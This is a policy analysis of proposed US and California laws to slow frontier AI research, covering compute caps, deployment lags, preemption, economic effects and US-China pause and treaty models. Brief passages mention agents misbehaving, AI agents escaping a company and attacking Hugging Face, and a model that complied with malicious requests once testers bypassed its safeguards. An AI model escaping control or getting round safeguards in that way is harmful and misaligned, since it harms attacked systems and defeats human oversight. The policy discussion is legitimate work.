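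Warner had introduced another bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. It would also require companies to give the government access to their frontier models. The law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that a company would not have to get approval before releasing a model or fix the problems that testers found. The NSA's director would only send the company guidance. The bill identifies frontier models by their capabilities rather than by a fixed compute threshold, so it would still cover a dangerous model if better algorithms allowed it to be trained with less compute.

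The strictest proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason argued in November, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the list of traits would cover existing systems. If so, companies would have to withdraw products that people already use, and the bill would lose many potential supporters. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would not affect existing products, but lawmakers would still have to define how much help from AI makes research count as self-improvement.

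### California's SB 27

On December 7, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with the support of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It would give legal force to a research compute cap and a deployment lag, beginning on April 1, 2027. The bill leaves the size of the cap and the length of the lag blank. A California bill normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to take effect that soon.

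The bill covers any "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland and colleagues, this is a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The spending requirement addresses David Sacks's objection that a compute threshold alone would eventually cover startups.

During the lag, a company could still use a new model internally for safety and security work. From July 2027, the governor's emergency services office could also restrict the rate of AI progress in other ways and set a minimum share of compute for safety. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, companies would also have to publish monthly reports on their models and how they divide their compute.

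Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their list of its weaknesses is more persuasive than their praise. They think it could gain a year or so, though they call that estimate quite optimistic.

They worry most about the exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether new small models would defeat the lag depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the best older model took 10²⁶ FLOP, a new model at the threshold would match it once algorithms became ten times as efficient:

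time in months = 12 × ln(10) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency).

That is 25 months if efficiency grows threefold each year, 12 months if tenfold, and about 7 months if 60-fold. A lag of several months would still hold despite the exemption at moderate rates of progress, but not at the fastest published estimate. Companies could shorten these times by training the small model on a larger one's output. Congress could avoid the problem by applying the lag to every model a covered company uses for research, with a narrow exception for old models.

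The exemption also weakens the definition of a covered company, because only research on models above the threshold counts toward the $1 billion. A company that spent $3 billion on research could escape the cap by moving a little over $2 billion of it to smaller models. Counting all AI research spending would prevent this.

The bill starts verification too late. It requires independent checks of companies' reports only from October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and gives the regulator no auditing power before then. At a 15 percent cap and the AI Futures Project's growth rate, research compute would have returned to its old level about a month before the first check. One of the bill's analysts has a median forecast of May 2027 for when AI will outperform human AI researchers, and the others expect this later the same year. California may be waiting for enough qualified verifiers,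 but it could let the attorney general demand job logs from the first day, or start with the evaluators already working inside the companies.

The bill has two other loopholes. Each company could choose how to measure its computing power, and startups could use a company's newest model for AI research and pass the results back to the company, without any wait and without using up its cap. Congress could require one published method of measurement and count any research that a covered company commissions or later buys toward its cap.

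The penalties could be much stronger than those in the federal draft. A company could owe up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, per violation per day. The percentage is also left blank. At 0.1 percent, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe up to $50 million a day, about 35 times the cost of running 30,000 hidden chips. But only the attorney general could sue, and executives would face no criminal charges.

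| | Amodei's principles | Great American AI Act draft | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, including internal ones | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on frontier research |
| Limit on pace | Wait of 60 to 90 days, plus capability thresholds | None | Research compute cap and lag, with the amounts left blank |
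| Inspection | Embedded evaluators and licensed testers | Auditors licensed by CAISI | Independent checks from October 2028 |
| Power to stop training | A government agency, by a defined process | None for an agency | State emergency office may restrict progress from July 2027 |
| State laws | May go further in most areas | Overridden on AI development for three years | Not applicable |

### Other state laws

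California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws for frontier developers, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law treats an incident as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An AI's rapid self-improvement might not meet that definition until something had gone badly wrong.

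New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

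California may soon strengthen its own AI law, SB 53. AB 1, introduced on the same day as SB 27, would add embedded evaluators and stronger enforcement to SB 53 and put recursive self-improvement on its list of catastrophic risks, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). The speaker of the State Assembly is a coauthor of the bill, which improves its chances. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that lawmakers also announced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns.

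State limits could have national effects because most frontier developers are headquartered in California. But a company might argue that the state can't control research in a Texas data center. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even if the farm was in another state. A limit on research, however, is less closely tied to what a company sells in California.

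### The fight over preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law, and preemption may determine whether any limit takes effect soon. The case for preemption is strongest for a slowdown rule. If California defined capability research one way and New York another, a company would need two sets of accounts for the same chips, and auditors could reach different results. A single federal limit would avoid this and also bind companies that left California.

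But the bills in Congress would remove state limits without adding a federal one. The Great American AI Act draft would void state laws that specifically target AI development for three years, but not laws on how people use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that this could override the three existing state laws on frontier developers, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Illinois's law would survive. The official summary supports DLA Piper's reading, because audits of how developers control catastrophic risk look much like regulation of AI development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* warns of a similar conflict with the new California bills. Three years without state limits would cover the whole period in which SB 27 is meant to buy time.

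The FRONTIER Act has a more serious version of the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that its preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the private auditing market meant to replace state oversight would take years to develop. Congress could prevent this gap in oversight by leaving each state rule in force until the matching federal rule is in operation.

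The companies disagree about this trade. OpenAI's June plan describes preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors it depends on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal system were at least as strict as the state laws it replaced. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says preemption should be "surgical" and leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety. By November, Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed.

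Trump has tried to remove state AI laws without replacing them with a federal standard. The Senate rejected one attempt 99 to 1 in 2025, a vote the Office of Sen. Mark Warner cited in opposing a renewed White House push. Trump then signed an order to curtail the laws, but Parekh notes that both Republican and Democratic states kept passing them. The White House wants to preempt state laws but can't easily do it alone, so supporters of a slowdown could offer preemption in exchange for binding limits. This would be a bad bargain if the limits were vague or took effect later than the preemption.

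### Votes in the new Congress

Most American adults think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026. The finding suggests that a politician could support a slowdown without defying public opinion, but it doesn't show which rule people want or how much they would give up for it. They may be thinking of jobs, electricity prices or false information rather than losing control of AI.

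The midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 3, 2027. Candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centers also won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Parekh reads these results as a setback for the administration's approach to AI, but they are stronger evidence that voters want action on data centers than that voters want a research cap. In September, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a bipartisan pair, pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate Democrats are preparing broader legislation.

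Even a party that controls Congress may not agree on how to regulate AI. Democrats generally want heavier regulation than Republicans do, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found members of each party "all over the map". Supporters of a bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump, who wants the United States to stay ahead of China, could then veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 representatives and 67 senators.

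Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him with many Republican votes. Attaching a slowdown to a defense bill would make the slowdown politically harder to veto. But members had supported the annual bill for decades for other reasons, and they could drop a controversial AI section during negotiations.

A smaller law is more plausible while Trump is president. It could make the White House accord's audits a legal requirement, fund CAISI, and require confidential compute disclosures, all of which fit commitments the administration has endorsed. But Trump might see it as a step toward limits he opposes. If supporters waited for a new president in January 2029, they would be ten months past OpenAI's target date for having an automated AI researcher.

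Support from AI company employees could help in California before it helps in Washington. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who welcomed the state bills, although one OpenAI employee had doubts about capping research as a share of compute. He also thinks SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier. The employees gave personal opinions, and their companies' lobbyists may take a different position once the blanks in the bills are filled in with numbers.

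### What investors and the economy stand to lose

Economic pressure against a law would probably grow after it passed, when its costs became visible. A fall in AI companies' share prices would reduce many people's retirement savings. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, helped by business investment in AI. If growth fell soon after the AI slowdown began, opponents would blame the law whether or not it was the cause.

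Debt makes a sudden change more dangerous. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). Lenders are counting on revenue from data centers that are still under construction. The Bank of England warned that AI financing had become circular and opaque, so trouble at one company could spread to others in ways investors don't foresee.

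The type of limit would affect who loses. A full pause would idle chips that companies had borrowed money to buy. A cap on research computing would let companies use the same chips to serve customers. If customers wanted the extra computing, companies would earn more and might keep buying chips. If they didn't, prices would fall and companies would cancel chip orders, which would hurt chipmakers and their lenders most. Parekh's argument that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not, is therefore too simple.

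Some investors might welcome a limit that bound every company, since companies would spend less on research they do mainly to keep up with each other. Investors would be more likely to support the limit if Congress announced it well in advance and phased it in. But advance notice would also give companies time to finish large training runs and stockpile research before the limit began. A temporary ceiling during the notice period could reduce that rush.

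### Capture by companies and abuse by officials

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Mowshowitz answers that the California bills restrict only the frontier companies, which puts them at a disadvantage. He is right about the direct burden, at least for SB 27, whose $1 billion spending test would exclude almost every startup. But established companies could still benefit if they got a federal law that overrode stricter state rules, chose lenient auditors, or persuaded officials that the limits don't cover their research.

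Amodei's plan guards against one form of this by keeping product liability alongside regulation, so that a company couldn't defend itself in court just by showing it had followed the rules. The Great American AI Act draft would instead protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. This might persuade more firms to become auditors, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful. Letting CAISI assign auditors and repeat some of their work would partly make up for that.

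More recent events support the fear that officials will punish a company they dislike. In August five Democratic senators demanded that the administration explain its treatment of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) criticized the administration's standards for judging security risks. Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favoritism, and in November for a defined procedure that officials would have to follow before blocking a training run. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such protection, but its rivals might need it under a different president.

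Published criteria and written reasons would reduce the danger. Giving the decision to a bipartisan commission would help less than it once would have. Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, although the statute allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty.

A uniform percentage cap gives officials fewer chances to favor a company than case-by-case judgments of its models. SB 27 includes both kinds of power, since its emergency office could add restrictions to the fixed cap and lag. A safer version would let the office tighten the cap for all companies at once, within a range lawmakers set, and require court approval to stop a single company's training run for more than a few days.

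## Holding a slowdown while other countries advance

A US law would slow American companies but leave Chinese ones free to continue. How long the United States could keep such a law without losing its lead depends on how quickly Chinese developers could catch up. Estimates of how long that would take start from the gaps in model quality and compute between the two countries.

### How far ahead American companies are

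Analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models by how long ago American models could do what the best Chinese models can do now. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts the gap at several months or more, and the AI Futures Project assumes four to eight months. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and Anthropic notes that Chinese companies seem to be keeping more of their best models private.

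The gap in compute is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten to one and growing. Anthropic cites one study's projection of about eleven to one if Washington tightens its restrictions, and another's that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

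Those ratios may understate what Chinese developers can use. They have used smuggled chips and also rented restricted American chips abroad. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in presenting chips as decisive. But executives at leading Chinese AI companies also say the chip shortage is one of their main constraints.

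### What followers copy

Chinese developers do their own research and also learn from American models, partly through distillation, which is training one model on another's output. Anthropic describes Chinese companies using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Distillation costs far less than the original research but depends on it, so a slowdown in the United States would leave Chinese developers with less to copy.

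Economist Li Gan's model of two rival countries, which supplied the catch-up times mentioned earlier, includes this effect. Each month the follower's progress is

own research + 10.6 percent of the remaining gap.

The second part covers everything the follower learns from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as the gap narrows, and it slows until its progress comes only from its own research. That is why a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. In Gan's baseline, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first. The 12 months are the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan chose the rate of copying to match, so the 81 percent is not a measurement.

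The commentary *America First* also argues that pacing American AI would very plausibly slow open models from the rest of the world. The size of the effect depends on the rule. A research compute cap would delay better American models and therefore foreign copies of them. Under a deployment lag, a Chinese developer with an account could use a new American model for AI research on the day it went on sale, while the company that built it would still have to wait.

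Theft is more serious, since stolen weights would close the gap at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight and, citing a 2024 RAND study, argues that AI companies are not on track to keep out state hackers. A slowdown would give the companies time to improve their security. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it to only 13.3 months.

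### Whether more compute makes a slowdown affordable

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research. As AI agents do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more agents and more experiments. The leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good models. Research speed increases less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. An American company could give up part of this advantage by using some of its chips for safety and security.

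The two figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute (3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9). The table applies that relationship to caps of different sizes, assuming both companies would otherwise use 64 percent of their compute for capability research.

| American cap on research compute | Research compute, compared with the Chinese company | Research speed, compared with the Chinese company |
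|---|---|---|
| None (64%) | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 37% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 18% | Equal | Equal |
| 15% | 0.8 times | 0.9 times |
| 5% | 0.3 times | 0.5 times |

Parrack suggests the United States might keep its research compute at about twice China's, which here means a cap of 37 percent. The argument therefore supports a moderate cap much better than the 15 percent cap in Larsen and Dean's example. At 15 percent, the American company would do its own research slightly more slowly than the Chinese company, which could also keep copying.

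The United States would also have far more chips left for running AI. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, while the United States has nine units and matches that half. The American advantage in what remains is

(9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 17 to 1.

Those chips could run AI workers throughout the economy and the armed forces, including several defenders for each Chinese AI attacker. This numerical advantage is reassuring if the two countries' models are about equally good, but less so if one much better model could defeat many weaker ones.

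Parrack adds that a slowdown might reduce overall speed only a little, because accidents also cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. Avoiding such setbacks would recover some time, but delays of that length at one company don't show that the time recovered would fully offset a year's slowdown.

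Parrack's analysis considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its companies' chips while American companies kept theirs apart. Parrack calculates that even if China put half of its compute into research, each leading American company could match it with a small fraction of its own. A company with a quarter of American compute would need 22 percent of its chips, which it could spare, but this is again more than a 15 percent cap would allow.

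A slowdown justified by the compute gap also needs export controls that work, and these might fail during the slowdown. If China tripled its compute while the American supply stayed the same, the leading American company's compute advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times, and its research would be only about 8 percent faster even without a cap.

The third danger is that the United States loses its lead by accident, for instance because officials misjudge how close China is. Keeping research compute at twice China's would leave some room for error, and better security would prevent the most sudden way of losing the lead. Officials would still need good intelligence on Chinese models that nobody outside China can test.

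### The case that slowing alone gives the lead away

Critics of a unilateral slowdown think the United States shouldn't give up any of its lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In May Anthropic argued that whichever country is ahead will shape the rules for AI, and that China would use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. It thought the United States could extend its lead to 12–24 months by 2028 if it stopped distillation and closed the gaps in export controls.

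A US slowdown could also increase the danger it was meant to reduce if it let a less careful developer reach the frontier first. A close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models with less testing, and Chinese developers have been less open about their tests. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

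Some people who want AI development to stop think one country can't do it alone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause might gain about six months. Their estimate covers only the gap itself, while Gan's 12 months also include the effect of slower copying. If talks with China failed after a pause, Lifland would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

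How the United States slows down also matters when China doesn't. Gan simulated several American policies in which the follower keeps racing. In the second column of the table, the danger ends when either country builds AI that surpasses human experts in every field, perhaps because that country can then stop the other's program. In the third, the slower country keeps going, and the danger lasts until both have built such AI.

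| American policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Chance if the other country continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Deployment lag | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The lag and the risk ceiling do worse than racing in the second column because they slow the leader late, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up while doing less safety research. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time late, but this result supports gaining it early if the United States has to slow down alone. The percentages depend on an assumed 75 percent chance that a single full-speed program causes a catastrophe. The third column is more worrying, because none of the policies makes the world safe if China carries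 on regardless.

### A pause that both countries keep

Gan also asks when two rivals would agree to pause and keep their word. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, each country pays its share of the monitoring and then either pauses or secretly continues. The table gives the value of each outcome to the country choosing, before subtracting the cost of monitoring.

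| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The values come from simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one gets ahead by cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff, and advancing subtracts 0.8. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Both prefer this to a race, but each would do better still by cheating while the other paused.

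Monitoring has to remove that temptation. If inspectors would discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The other country then restarts its own research, and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, or a 32 percent chance of discovery in time.

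Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Each country pays 27 × *m*, and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056. Putting the two limits together, the pause holds only while

*w* ≥ 0.383 / 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months.

The time available to respond to cheating shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply. Their models stop improving, but their data centers keep growing, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later therefore has more chips and catches up with the leader sooner. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 7.1 months if it started after 18 months. In month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause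 is worth to either country.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan assumes it cuts the chance of catastrophe under a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 percent. The pause is then worth 2.6, cheating is less tempting, and the countries need only 5.4 months to respond, or about 3.4 months if monitoring is half the price. The pause doesn't fail at month 31.8 in that case, because it was due to last 36 months and by then the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up.

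The countries in Gan's model are a generic leader and follower, and its values for survival, control and monitoring are illustrative. The model shows which terms would make an agreement last, but its dates aren't forecasts. Governments might also reject a monitoring system that missed 68 percent of secret programs, even if cheating brought no gain on average.

The dates depend heavily on how fast the follower does its own research. Gan's baseline follower does research at 13 percent of the leader's speed, while the figures from Parrack imply about 53 percent (1 / 1.9). In Gan's model, a follower at 42 percent would catch up in 7.6 months, and the pause would fail after month 2.5. At 71 percent, it would catch up in six months, and the pause could not begin at the baseline price of monitoring. If Chinese developers depend less on copying than Gan assumes, the pause would need cheap monitoring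 from the first day.

Because new chips shorten the response time, an agreement could also limit how many each country adds. Such a limit would matter a great deal for the AI Futures Project's own proposal, a five-year US-China pause beginning in 2035.

### What a treaty would contain

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that goes much further than a pause between two countries. The United States and China would lead it through an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

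The upper limit is below the compute used for some 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones at that scale. Sixteen H100s, the largest group allowed outside monitored buildings, would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Better algorithms would let small training runs produce more capable models, so the treaty would also restrict some research.

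Unlike an American law, an agreement of this kind would let the two governments check each other's chips and jointly put pressure on third countries. Scher and colleagues think a deal that covered only the United States and China would fail once the next closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years. Under their draft, members would offer other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses. Members would impose sanctions and export controls on countries that refused, and would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. The United States and China wouldn't have to trust each other, since each would also gather its own intelligence.

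Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed treaty would end the American lead, mean forgoing useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, risk exposing secrets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. The halt might last for decades. They consider this better than a race that could end in human extinction, and propose introducing the treaty in stages because the political will for it doesn't exist yet. People who think the danger is smaller, or that a year or two of safety research would be enough, have much less reason to accept the treaty.

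### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have begun to talk about AI risks. On September 20, 2026, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping approved a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue later that week. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

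In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other could help if AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, the way OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. It wouldn't expose a secret training run, because each government decides what to report.

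Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it quotes no figures or limits. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that Trump said the same day that he opposed strong regulation and wouldn't allow it.

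The most specific result was an agreement, reported by Bessent, that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how this will work. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. This helps preserve the compute gap that would allow the country to slow down on its own. But it also makes an agreement less attractive to China, so American negotiators might eventually have to offer a concession on chips, such as supplying them to monitored data centers.

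### Starting with American companies

The United States could begin verification at home without waiting for a treaty. IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify them. American negotiators would have a better case if US companies had already kept accurate job logs and passed audits for several months. The negotiators could then show which checks worked, how much they cost and how often they raised false alarms.

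That experience would help with two of the most important terms in Gan's model. Auditors who had practiced on American data centers could probably monitor a treaty more cheaply, and halving the cost extends the baseline pause by about 13 months. A government that already knew how each company was using its chips could also lift its limits quickly if China cheated. In the model, a two-month delay in restarting shortens the pause by eight months.

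Domestic audits wouldn't be enough to convince China, which would have to assume that the American government might help its companies cheat. But the two governments could test some of the equipment together before exchanging any secrets. Each could set up a small trusted cluster, run a publicly available model on it, and let the other's engineers try to hide a training job. A failed test would do little harm and would show both sides what to fix.

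Until an agreement exists, the US needs a way to adjust its own limit in response to Chinese progress. Congress could let an agency raise a cap on research compute if intelligence agencies found that the US lead over China had fallen below a set number of months, and require it to lower the cap if the lead grew. The agency would have to publish its decision and let a few cleared members of Congress see the evidence, because AI companies would have a strong incentive to claim that China was about to catch up.
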